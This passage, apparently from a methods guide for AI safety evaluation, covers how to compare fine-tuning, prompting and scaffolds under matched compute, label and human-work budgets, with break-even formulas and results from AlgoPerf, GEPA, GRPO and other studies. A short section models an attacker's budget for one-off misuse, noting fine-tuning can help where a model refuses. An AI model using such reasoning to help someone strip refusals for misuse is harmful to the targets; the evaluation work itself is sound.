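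Repeated runs show whether a crossing is real. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for models that also handle images, sound and video, runs each agent three times on each task and reports the average. Each run gets 24 hours on eight GPUs, and the agent has no memory of earlier attempts. An average can hide one failed run among two good ones, so it helps to plot the individual runs too. In Rank and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on the software-call test with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so some of its runs succeeded and others failed almost completely.

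The spread in the overall averages was much smaller, but so were the differences between agents. The top four scored between 20.2% and 23.2%, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.4 points over three runs. If two methods' curves cross within a margin like that, the evaluator should report the range of budgets where neither is clearly ahead and run more seeds there before naming a winner.

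## Costs outside the budget: tuning, labels and human work

Two methods can use equal compute in their final runs, each with a complete schedule, and still cost very different amounts to prepare. One team may have tried 40 learning rates beforehand while the other spent a week writing prompts. An evaluator who matches only the final runs may therefore leave out most of the cost. The fine-tuning run in the earlier 30-minute example took 4 GPU-hours, or $8 at $2 per GPU-hour, while one eight-hour day of prompt writing costs $400 at an assumed $50 per hour.

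Six costs often fall outside the budget, and leaving them out tends to help some methods more than others.

| Cost left out | Who usually gains from the omission |
|---|---|
| Earlier searches over settings | Methods with many sensitive settings, which often means fine-tuning |
| Hours spent writing prompts and code | Handwritten prompts and scaffolds |
| Labelled data | Fine-tuning on demonstrations, and to a lesser degree automated prompt search |
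| Graders | Reinforcement learning and prompt search, which may need thousands of scores |
| Help from a stronger model | Fine-tuning on demonstrations that the stronger model wrote, or a search in which it rewrites the prompts |
| Defaults that other people tuned | Older and widely used methods |

Inherited defaults are easy to miss because nobody in the study had to tune them. The second-placed entry in the 2026 AlgoPerf results is an accidental example. It was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a long-memory average of past gradients to AdamW. Its settings phased that average in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads lasted at most about 113,000, so the average hardly took effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the entry as just a very well-tuned AdamW. Another entry, with different settings, did use the long-memory average and came twelfth.

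The bias can also favour a new method if its inventors tune it at length but try only a few settings for the baseline. Card, Schwartz and colleagues re-examined two published results in *Show Your Work* (2019) and estimated how much random search was needed to reproduce them. In one, the baselines' tuning budget looked too small. In the other, the reported score implied about 18 GPU-days of search that the original paper had not mentioned.

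### The expected best of several tries

A tuning budget is the number of configurations, or the compute, that a method may use to choose its settings. A larger one raises the expected best score, as the earlier example of 10 and 100 candidate prompts showed. For *k* independent tries, Card and colleagues give the expected best score as

E[best of *k*] = Σ *v* × (P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*k* − P(*V* < *v*)^*k*)

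where *V* is the score of one try and the sum runs over every possible score *v*. All *k* tries score at most *v* with probability P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*k*. Subtracting the probability that they all score below *v* leaves the probability that the best is exactly *v*.

Suppose a randomly chosen setting scores 50, 55 or 60 with equal chance. One try averages 55. With four tries:

- the best is 50 with probability (1/3)⁴ = 1/81
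- the best is 55 with probability (2/3)⁴ − (1/3)⁴ = 15/81
- the best is 60 with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 65/81

With four tries, the first method's average is (50 × 1 + 55 × 15 + 60 × 65)/81, or about 59. Suppose a rival method is two points better at every setting, with possible scores of 52, 57 and 62. With one try it averages 57, about two points below the worse method with four.

The extra four points are real if some settings work better than others, in which case the chosen one should do about as well on new tasks. If the scores differed only by luck on a small validation set, the chosen setting will average 55 again. Scoring on new tasks removes that luck, but it doesn't make up for having tried fewer settings for the competing method.

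Card and colleagues recommend plotting the expected best score against the number of tries. This requires no further training, because the expected best score can be estimated from the scores of a random search. They compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a small neural network on labelling the sentiment of film reviews, using 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten tries, and the network had the higher expected accuracy with more.

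Another of their experiments is closer to elicitation. They built a sentiment classifier on three kinds of word representation: fixed word vectors, a pretrained language model called ELMo with its weights frozen, and ELMo with fine-tuning. Here they measured the budget as the total training time of the search. Fixed vectors gave the best expected result with less than two hours, frozen ELMo between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo at around ten days. ELMo is long obsolete, but the experiment shows that whether fine-tuning looks worthwhile can depend on the tuning budget.

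*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low. If three trials scored 61, 64 and 70, the formula gives an expected best of two of 67.0, because it allows the same trial to be counted twice. Averaging the best scores from the three pairs of different trials gives 68.0, which removes the bias. A curve based on few trials can still mislead. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) found that single-line estimates can contradict one another when data are scarce, with nothing to warn the reader, and proposed drawing confidence bands around the curve.

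The formula also assumes the tries are independent. In a prompt search such as GEPA, each new prompt builds on earlier ones, so the formula doesn't describe progress within a search. It does apply when someone runs the whole search five times with different random seeds and reports the best result.

### AlgoPerf's two tuning rulesets

AlgoPerf has two rulesets for tuning, and entrants choose which to compete under. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams.

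Under external tuning, an entrant declares a range of settings to search, which must be the same for every workload. The organisers draw five configurations from it (the original rules allowed 20), run each one, and count the time of the fastest. They repeat this with five random seeds and take the median. The procedure imitates a user who has several machines and can try a few settings at once.

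Under self-tuning, the user sets nothing. The algorithm may use fixed defaults or adjust its settings as it trains. Any time it spends trying settings counts as training time, which is why these entries had the tripled limit.

Distributed Shampoo, which scales the updates of related weights jointly, won under external tuning. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a tuned version of NAdamW, and four other entries also scored above that baseline. Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. The other four entries scored between 0 and 0.33, compared with 0.82 for the baseline. So half of the ten externally tuned entries beat the baseline when the time spent on five tuning tries didn't count, but only one of the five self-tuning entries did when tuning time counted. Schedule-Free AdamW didn't need the longer time limit for self-tuning, since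 it finished every workload that it trained successfully within the ordinary limit. The 2026 edition cut the self-tuning limit to 1.5 times the ordinary one.

The organisers also entered Schedule-Free AdamW, the self-tuning winner, in the external contest, where it would have come eighth. Distributed Shampoo was about 24% faster on the seven workloads that both algorithms trained, but its time is the fastest of five trials on five machines. Even if all five trials had stopped as soon as the fastest reached the target, they would have used about four times as many GPU-hours as the single Schedule-Free AdamW run.

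For the 2026 edition, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on nine workloads. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, and projected that time for some runs that missed the target. With one configuration for all nine workloads, NAdamW's best average was 0.99 and Muon's was 0.93. With the best configuration for each workload, Muon reached 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. Muon is therefore the better choice for someone who can run a large search on every new task, and NAdamW for someone who wants one setting for every task. DiLoCo had the best expected score with five tries or fewer, because only one of its 100 configurations failed badly, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it as the number of tries grew.

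Neither ruleset counts the work of choosing the search range or the defaults. Dahl and colleagues used tens of thousands of tuning trials for their original baselines. A competition can ignore this work if its purpose is to show later users what to expect, since they get the settings ready-made, but it has to count the work if its purpose is to show which idea took less effort to get working.

### Charging for a search, and sharing a fixed cost

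Researchers who count preparation still have to decide which parts to include. *All You Need is One* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) counts rival methods' searches against them. The paper studies soft prompts, which are sets of vectors that training adjusts and the model reads alongside the input. Soft prompts aren't text, and making them takes training data and gradients, so they have more in common with fine-tuning than with ordinary prompting.

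Most soft-prompt methods need a search for the best number of vectors, and some also need one for a rank, which sets the size of an added matrix. Liu and colleagues' method, Capsule Prompt-Tuning, avoids the first search because it uses a single vector at each layer, combined with an average of the model's representation of the input. Liu and colleagues compared total training time, including these searches, on six language tasks with a model of 220 million parameters.

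| Method | Searches counted | Total time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule Prompt-Tuning | None | 1.00× | 77.51 |
| P-Tuning v2 | Length | 8.37× | 76.94 |
| Prompt-Tuning | Length | 8.77× | 72.13 |
| M-IDPG | Length and rank | 12.58× | 76.96 |
| LoPA | Length and rank | 14.93× | 77.98 |

LoPA scored highest but was the slowest method, so the case for Capsule Prompt-Tuning is that it scored within half a point of LoPA in a fifteenth of the time.

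The time ratios depend heavily on how thorough a search Liu and colleagues assumed. If one run of Prompt-Tuning takes about as long as one run of their method, a ratio of 8.77 corresponds to trying roughly nine lengths. A user who tried three would find Prompt-Tuning about three times slower, and one who copied a length from an earlier paper would see little difference. The comparison also counts only settings specific to each framework, such as length and rank, so it leaves out the choice of learning rates, though Liu and colleagues trained their own method with different ones. They also tested their method with longer prompts and in four variants, and so learned that one vector is enough. Later users needn't repeat those tests, but users who inherit a good length for a rival method needn't search for one either. At least two of the rivals' scores come from another paper, while the times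 come from Liu and colleagues' own setup, so the scores and times may come from different runs.

Leaving a cost out can also be reasonable if many runs share it. RHO loss is one of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tested for choosing training examples. It first trains a small proxy model on held-out data. During the main training, it looks at a large batch and keeps the examples with the highest value of

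loss of the main model − loss of the proxy model

A high value suggests that the main model has not yet learned the example but could. A mislabelled example usually has a high loss under both models, so the subtraction tends to exclude it.

The method requires three extra computations: training the proxy, running it over the whole training set to store its losses, and running the main model on each large batch to select examples. In their main comparison, Kaddour and colleagues counted only the selection toward the time limit, because one proxy can serve many training runs. Training the proxy took six hours, which would add 50% to a single 12-hour run, or 5% to each of ten such runs that shared it.

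Leaving the proxy's training out of the budget helped RHO loss, but after 24 hours its validation loss was still 2.16, compared with 2.10 for ordinary training. Counting the proxy could only have widened the gap, so the conclusion is safe. If RHO loss had won narrowly, readers would have needed to know how many runs would share the proxy. An evaluator who trains a grader for one test of one model can't spread that training across other runs and should count all of it.

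### Labels as a separate budget

Compute limits reflect little of the work that goes into labels. A fine-tuning run can process 100 expert-written answers in seconds, even though they took weeks to write. When experts are scarce, the supply of labels may limit an elicitation effort long before the supply of GPUs does.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, therefore set the budget in labels. They priced each high-quality label at one notional dollar. Weak labels, which came from a small model and were often wrong, cost $0.10 each in the main experiments. Both training and validation labels counted towards the budget. They then tried to elicit yes-or-no judgements from Llama-3 8B with budgets from a few dollars to several thousand.

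The best way to spend a labeling budget depended on its size. Averaged over five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best up to $64, because $64 buys too few good labels to train on. From $256 to somewhere below $1,024, it was best to buy a mixture and train on the weak labels before the good ones. From $1,024, good labels alone were best.

They also compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning at equal label cost. The table shows average accuracy on three tasks, using the best mix of labels for each budget. Guessing would score 50%.

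| Method | $5 | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with two examples in each prompt | – | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |

At $5 there were too few labels to fine-tune, so prompting won by default. At $17 the two were too close to separate, given standard deviations of 3 to 7 points. From $65, fine-tuning was clearly better, and including two weakly labelled examples in each prompt raised its accuracy by up to five points. Prompting's flat results across budgets may understate what it can do, because the examples used bare "0" and "1" as answers and the budget did not cover hours spent improving the wording.

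The prices are assumptions, though Mallen and Belrose found the same general pattern with weak labels at $0.50 and $0.01. A larger problem is that the budgets omit the correct labels used to train the small model, which numbered 8,000 for each task where that many were available. At $1 each, 8,000 labels would cost $8,000, more than any budget in the table. This doesn't matter if the small model stands in for cheap, error-prone human labelling. But an evaluator who copied the procedure literally would have to pay for those labels, and would probably do better to fine-tune the larger model on them directly.

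The number of labels needed also depends on the model. On a multiple-choice exam, 256 good labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. A label budget that favours prompting on a small model may favour fine-tuning on a large one.

### Whether human hours can be matched

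Giving two teams 20 hours each can rule out large differences in effort, but not differences in skill or knowledge. Twenty hours from someone who has written hundreds of prompts isn't equivalent to 20 hours from a beginner. The order of work also matters, because a person who spends the first 20 hours on prompts learns where the model goes wrong, and that knowledge helps them choose fine-tuning data.

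One response is to take people out of the timed comparison. Card and colleagues call manual search the least reproducible way of choosing settings, because different practitioners make different decisions. Anyone can repeat a random search over a declared range, and its compute is easy to count. Kasimbeg and colleagues go further in their report on the first competition, asking inventors to publish complete algorithms, each with its defaults or search range and a recommended tuning procedure, ideally one that adapts to the user's tuning budget. For prompting, the equivalent would be a fixed starting prompt and an automated search with a stated number of rollouts. People still have to design these procedures, but they do that work earlier and other users can reuse it.

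Full automation leaves out much of what skilled people contribute, which is a serious loss when the aim is to find out what a model can do. Dahl and colleagues' alternative is an open competition where supporters of each method prepare their own entry under common rules. Effort remains unequal, but nobody has to tune a rival's method, so a losing team can't blame a careless baseline. A safety tester could do the same on a small scale by assigning fine-tuning to one team and prompting to another, with the same development tasks and deadline.

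Testing on unseen tasks limits how much uncounted hours of human work can help, because people can't adjust their settings to those tasks. In their first competition, the AlgoPerf organisers added six altered workloads, which they could create only after entrants had frozen their code. These hardly changed the ranking, perhaps because entrants knew they were coming and so avoided tailoring their settings to the known workloads. The organisers recommend dropping the altered workloads because they take too much compute and staff time.

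If only a few people are available, an evaluator can have half of them start with prompting and half with fine-tuning, then switch, and average the results. This spreads the benefit of experience across both methods. It also helps to publish each person's hours and relevant experience, along with the score after each day's work. If the prompting score is still rising on the last day and the fine-tuning score has been flat for a week, the prompting work was unfinished even though both methods received equal hours.

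## One-off training cost and the cost of each answer

An evaluator who has counted tuning, labels and human work also has to count the compute used to answer the test questions. Scaffolds and long prompts add compute to every answer and fine-tuning does not, so two methods with equal preparation budgets can have unequal total budgets, and the gap grows with every question.

### Total cost and the break-even number

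If a method costs *P* to prepare and *q* per query, its total cost over *n* queries is

total cost = *P* + *nq*

Suppose method A costs more to prepare than method B but less per query. Their totals are equal when *P*_A + *nq*_A = *P*_B + *nq*_B, which gives the break-even number of queries:

*n** = (*P*_A − *P*_B) / (*q*_B − *q*_A)

B uses less total compute below this number, and A uses less above it. The formula leaves out scores, so it settles the choice only if the two methods perform about equally well.

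In the earlier 30-minute example, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters took 5.76 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Compare it with a scaffold that costs nothing to prepare but makes ten attempts at each question, where the fine-tuned model makes one. An attempt of 2,000 tokens takes 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, so the scaffold uses 2.88 × 10¹⁴ more per question, and

*n** = (5.76 × 10¹⁸) / (2.88 × 10¹⁴) = 20,000 questions.

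On a 500-question test, the scaffold's extra attempts together use only 2.5% as much compute as fine-tuning.

If the evaluator has already matched preparation compute, for example by letting the scaffold's developers use 5.76 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for testing versions of it, the two preparation amounts cancel. The break-even number falls to zero, and the scaffold uses more total compute from the first question. The table gives total compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

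| Questions | Fine-tuned model | Scaffold, no preparation | Scaffold, matched preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.78 | 0.16 | 5.92 |
| 20,000 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 12.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 37.8 | 320 | 326 |

With matched preparation, the two totals differ by 2.5% on the 500-question test and by a factor of almost nine after a million questions.

The break-even number also depends on whether compute is measured in arithmetic operations or GPU time. The eight GPUs in the example generate 20,000 tokens per second, so the scaffold takes one second per question and the fine-tuned model takes a tenth of a second. Measured in GPU time, the savings equal the 30 minutes of training after 2,000 questions instead of 20,000, because the GPUs do arithmetic ten times faster in training than in generation. The scaffold's extra work on 500 questions takes seven and a half minutes, or 25% of the training time.

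Counting calls is a poor way to estimate a scaffold's cost per query. *GVS5H* (2026) describes a coding scaffold that replaces one call with a plan, a brainstorm, up to ten rounds of work and a final pass. On average, this only roughly triples the output tokens and the bill. The choice of model affected token use more than the scaffold did. In a single call without the scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B wrote more than 20 times as many output tokens as either of the OpenAI models in the comparison. If the scaffold in the 30-minute example used three times the tokens of a single attempt, rather than ten times, fine-tuning would break even after 90,000 questions.

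### Long prompts and long answers

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) contains an early break-even estimate for fine-tuning and prompting. Its method, T-Few, trains a small set of scaling vectors inside an 11-billion-parameter model, which takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per task. The paper compares this with prompting GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and uses 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per question with a typical prompt of 41 worked examples. Training therefore used as much compute as answering about 20 questions with GPT-3.

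This comparison changes the model as well as the method. GPT-3 is 16 times larger, its architecture does twice as much arithmetic per parameter for each token, and the worked examples make each query 40 times longer. Only the longer queries come from prompting. If the 11-billion-parameter model had been prompted with the same examples, fine-tuning would have made up for its training compute after about 600 questions. Caching could push that number much higher, since the paper estimates that it would cut the compute for prompting about 41-fold when every question uses the same examples. For two models of the same size, that would remove nearly all of fine-tuning's compute advantage per query.

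The training compute figure also leaves out a step shared across tasks. Before fine-tuning on any task, the researchers trained the vectors on a general mixture of tasks, using 200 times as many examples as for one task. Leaving this step out is reasonable for someone who downloads the trained vectors, but anyone starting from scratch would have to include it.

Prompts can also differ greatly in running cost. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) scored candidate prompts on a cheap model, then used the best one on a more expensive model. In 36 of 48 comparisons, that prompt did at least as well as one from a full search on the expensive model. But the cheap search usually produced longer prompts, which can cost more per query, so they calculated how many queries it would take for that extra cost to use up the money saved on the search. The table shows five of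 their 12 cases, with extra tokens counted relative to the prompt from the full search.

| Task and model | Saved on search | Extra input tokens per query | Extra output tokens per query | Break-even queries | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $34.78 | 840 | 16 | 49,665 | 276,563 |
| HotpotQA, gpt-5.6-luna | $94.75 | 2,231 | −356 | 1,017,980 | None |
| LiveBench-Math, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.15 | −123 | 810 | 4,408 | 4,287 |
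| LiveBench-Math, Gemini 3.5 Flash | $86.40 | −857 | 213 | 137,440 | 48,397 |
| HoVer, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $71.17 | −447 | −437 | None | None |

"None" means the prompt from the cheap search cost no more per query, so no number of queries would cancel out the saving. This happened in four of the 12 cases without caching and in seven with it.

The earliest break-even, at about 4,400 queries, came from a prompt that shortened the input but led the model to write 810 more tokens per answer. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so an evaluator who compared only prompt lengths would have picked the wrong prompt as cheaper to run. Caching, which cuts the price of repeated input to a tenth, raised the break-even number in some cases and lowered it in others, because it reduced both the added cost of a longer prompt and the savings from a shorter one.

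Some studies treat the cost of preparation as negligible. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its most expensive prompt search cost less than $10, so it counts the search as a one-off expense and compares methods by the tokens they add to each prompt. This is sensible for a prompt that many people will reuse, but in a small test even a cheap search can cost more than it saves. Kapoor and colleagues found shorter prompts by searching longer, but these would lower the total cost only after 1,350 tasks, and their test had 200.

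### Spreading preparation over queries

A break-even number compares two methods at a time and ignores their scores. Micallef and Borg (2025), in *MELABenchv1*, instead give each model a single efficiency figure:

efficiency = performance / (training cost + inference cost per sample × samples)

Micallef and Borg compared small fine-tuned models with larger prompted ones on tasks in Maltese. On average, the fine-tuned mT5-Small took 7.19 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to train and 7.14 × 10⁹ per answer. The prompted Aya-101 needed no training for these tasks but took 5.84 × 10¹² per answer. The two models' total compute is equal after about 1,230 answers. The nine tasks for which compute was calculated have between 111 and 5,000 test questions each. At these averages, prompting would use less compute on four of the tests and fine-tuning on five, depending on the number of questions. As with T-Few, the models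 differ in size, so the figures don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

Because the ratio includes performance, the break-even point shifts in favour of the higher-scoring method. In the 30-minute example, if the fine-tuned model scores 80% and the scaffold 70%, their efficiencies are equal at about 17,300 questions instead of 20,000. If the scores are reversed, they are equal at about 23,200.

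The ratio can also favour the less useful model. A model that scores 40% with 1 unit of compute has a higher ratio than one that scores 79% with 2 units, although the second is far more useful for most purposes. A prompted model that uses no training compute has an infinite ratio before it answers anything. For a safety test, it is better to set a minimum score and compare how much compute each method needs to reach it.

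Micallef and Borg spread preparation over all the questions in a task. In Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, the preparation serves only the questions about one context, such as a document or a codebase. While the model would otherwise be idle, it reads the context and writes down conclusions that may help with later questions. It can then answer each question with less reasoning. If the preparation takes *S* tokens, each answer takes *b* tokens, and there are *k* questions about the context, the average cost per question is

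*S*/*k* + *tb*

where *t* is the price of a token written while a user waits, relative to one written in advance. Lin and colleagues set *t* to 10 because very fast generation can cost roughly ten times as much. With ten questions per context, the average cost fell by up to 2.5 times compared with one question per context.

Whether preparation is worthwhile can depend on the weight *t*. Suppose preparation takes 2,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 500 tokens to 100. With *t* = 10, each answer saves the equivalent of 4,000 tokens, so the first answer saves more than the preparation used. With *t* = 1, it takes five answers to save 2,000 tokens. An evaluator running a benchmark overnight should normally use *t* = 1 because no user is waiting.

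The number of questions per context matters as well as the total. If a thousand questions are spread evenly over 100 documents, ten questions share the preparation of each document. With a thousand documents, each document's preparation serves only one question. The questions also have to be somewhat predictable. Lin and colleagues found that preparation helped more when the question was easier to guess from the context.

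### Giving both sides the same extra spending

If one method uses more compute per answer, the method it is compared with should be allowed to put the same extra compute to good use. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) applies this principle to loops, which pass each token through some of a model's layers twice. A loop over *m* of a model's *N* layers multiplies the compute per token by (*N* + *m*)/*N*. The paper's smallest model has 24 layers and repeats six, so each token takes 1.25 times as much compute.

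They compared each looped model with a twin that had trained on the same data, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but without the loop. Each looped result has two possible comparators:

- The same-budget comparator is the twin with the same limit on tokens. It uses less compute, because each of its tokens is cheaper.
- The best-cheaper comparator is the twin's most accurate result, over several token limits, that used no more FLOPs than the looped model.

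At 0.8 billion parameters, the loop scored 48.3% on two mathematics tests and the twin scored 44.2% with the same token limit, a lead of 4.1 points. Against the best-cheaper comparator, the loop led by 2.9 points, 48.0% to 45.1%. Sukthanker and Cameron chose that comparator by its score on the test questions, which favours the twin, so the loop's remaining lead is fairly convincing. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the loop had no significant advantage in either comparison.

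They also tried giving the twin more training. This seems a natural use of the saving, since training is a one-off cost and the loop adds to the cost of every answer. With three times the fine-tuning data, the twin overtook the looped model. But the looped model also improved with more data, and regained the lead:

| Fine-tuning data | Twin | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 54.2% | 56.5% |
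| 300 million tokens | 60.1% | 64.1% |

These scores are averages over two training runs. Both models used budget forcing, a rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the token limit so that the model always writes an answer. The rule adds no compute per token, but it could have made the comparison misleading in the same way. If only the twin had used it, the twin would have won by 54.2% to 48.2%.

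Training only the twin for longer can be a fair comparison for someone choosing between more training and a loop. By the 2*N* and 6*N* approximations, tripling the twin's data takes as much compute as running the loop on about 2.1 billion tokens, even after allowing for the loop's own extra training. That is 2.1 million questions at 1,000 tokens each. On a test of a few thousand questions, the twin with triple the data has used far more compute in total, so its win is weak evidence about the loop. Someone expecting tens of millions of questions could justify the extra training for both models, and should compare them that way.

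Extra preparation is harder to judge when other conditions change with it. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline program for each of a set of prediction tasks from published scientific studies. The prompt did not insist on simplicity, but the programs had no GPU, no pretrained weights and limited running time, which kept them fairly simple. The researchers measured how much of the published deep-learning model's advantage each program recovered:

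baseline strength = (program's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the average. A strength of 1 means the program matched the published model. On nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues varied how much compute the agent could use before it submitted its predictions.

| Budget for each task | Mean strength |
|---|---|
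| One attempt, running for up to 30 minutes | 0.88 |
| One attempt, running for up to 150 minutes | 0.88 |
| Best of five 30-minute attempts | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of improvement | 0.92 |
| Five hours of improvement, up to 50 rounds | 0.96 |

Letting one program run five times as long, for up to 150 minutes, did not change the mean. Five separate attempts with the same total limit did slightly better. This suggests that the agent gained more from trying again than from running one program for longer, but none of the gains over a single attempt was statistically significant. The smallest p-value, after correcting for four comparisons, was 0.16, for the five-hour budget.

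The agents also saw different information. Ellington and colleagues removed details from the task documentation for the single 30-minute attempts and the best-of-five condition. In the other conditions, the documentation included the published model's score for most tasks, and in two of the five-hour runs the agent used such scores to estimate its test performance. The rise from 0.88 to 0.96 may therefore reflect more compute, better information or chance. An evaluator could separate these by repeating the single attempts with the fuller documentation and adding more tasks.

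### How many queries to assume

The number of questions in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much people will use a method. Benchmark designers choose that number to measure accuracy precisely enough at a reasonable cost. If an evaluator divides the compute used for preparation by the number of questions, a method can appear to need a lot of compute per answer merely because the test is short.

In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recorded a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, performing household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. A cheaper model then did new tasks with relevant recordings in its prompt, and handed a step to the strong model when its own attempts disagreed. This cut the cost of each task from $0.059 to $0.024, a saving of $0.035, but the 500 recordings cost $29.50. The savings cover that cost after 29.50/0.035, or 843 tasks.

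The ALFWorld test had only 134 tasks. With the recordings included, the cheaper system cost about $33 on that test, compared with $8 for the strong model throughout. On AppWorld, which tests work with everyday apps, the break-even number was 207 tasks, but the test had 168. Sarukkai and colleagues left the recordings out of their main cost figures to approximate large-scale use, and reported the break-even numbers separately. This is reasonable for their purpose, but their headline saving of 2.5 times on ALFWorld applies only to someone with many more tasks than the test contained. On AppWorld the cheaper system also solved fewer tasks, 66% compared with 82%, so passing the break-even number there does not mean getting the same work for less money.

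A benchmark should report the compute used for preparation separately from the compute used per query, so that readers can calculate the total for their own number of queries. To compare methods under equal conditions, the evaluator can cap both.

For a product, one-off training compute is best spread over the number of queries the developer forecasts it will handle before replacing the model, prompt or scaffold. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a system to recognise when a reasoning model can stop, estimates that preparing its data took 1,416 GPU-hours. If the system shortens reasoning by 30%, it would save that many GPU-hours over about 200,000 prompts with 16,000 tokens of reasoning each. The paper calls this number of prompts small next to the 9.9 million monthly downloads of the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, but downloads don't measure prompts, and most of those users will never install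 the new system. The estimate also leaves out the training that follows data preparation.

That forecast needs updating when the system changes. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) notes that changes in throughput or configuration move the break-even point. If a developer replaces the model every three months and has to fine-tune again each time, the cost of each training run is spread over only three months of queries.

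A one-time misuse may involve a single problem, such as finding one serious flaw in a piece of software. Per-query savings then matter little, and the attacker cares mainly about the chance of succeeding at least once. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* compares solvers without a preparation cost. With preparation included, an attacker with a total budget *C* can afford (*C* − *P*)/*q* attempts, and all of them fail with probability

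(1 − *p*)^((*C* − *P*)/*q*)

where *p* is again the chance that one attempt succeeds and attempts are independent. In the 30-minute example, fine-tuning costs as much as 180,000 attempts by the original model. An attacker who can afford twice the cost of fine-tuning must choose between 360,000 attempts with the original model and 180,000 with the fine-tuned one. If success is rare, fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance per attempt. With ten times the cost of fine-tuning to spend, an improvement of just over 11% is enough.

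Fine-tuning becomes more attractive if the attacker can make only a few attempts, for example because each failure may alert the target. It may also be the only option if the original model refuses every request or never succeeds. Once someone has published a fine-tuned version of an open model, other people can download it at almost no cost. An evaluator estimating what those people could do with it should therefore set *P* close to zero, however much the original training cost.

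## What budget-matched comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting have found

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare or combine weight updates and prompting on the same tasks. Three use both GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites prompts based on transcripts, and reinforcement learning. These three are better evidence about those two techniques than about prompting and fine-tuning in general.

### GEPA against GRPO

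GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, and each one gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If 3 of 12 attempts succeed and a success earns a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 12 fail or all 12 succeed, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that group.

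Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO and GEPA on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Both methods used the same training questions and the same program for each task. GRPO trained a low-rank adapter, while GEPA changed only the prompts.

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
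| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO used a fixed 24,000 rollouts, about six times GEPA's average, which makes GEPA's 5.9-point lead more convincing. The GEPA paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA's full search on that benchmark used 6.7 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

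Most of the prompting method's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search Wikipedia in several steps. On LiveBench-Math, the gap is less than one question out of about 120. GRPO scored six points higher on AIME-2025, though that test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times.

One likely reason for this pattern is that GEPA received more information per rollout. On the two Wikipedia tasks, its feedback listed the relevant documents the system had not found. GRPO received only a score. GEPA's ability to use written feedback is a real advantage, but its lead would probably be smaller with a grader that returns only pass or fail.

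The rollout counts also leave out some of the computation in both methods. By the 2*N* and 4*N* approximations, generating a rollout and then training an adapter on it takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it alone. If rollouts were equally long, GRPO therefore used about six times as many rollouts as GEPA but about 18 times as much arithmetic in Qwen3-8B.

GEPA's prompt-rewriting calls are uncounted. Each rewrite uses at least six rollouts, three before it and three after, so an average search can have made at most 656 calls. Even at that maximum, if each call processed four times as many tokens as a rollout, the rewriting model would need about 200 billion active parameters for GEPA's compute to match GRPO's. The true number of calls was probably much lower, because most of GEPA's rollouts were used for validation. GRPO therefore very likely used more compute overall.

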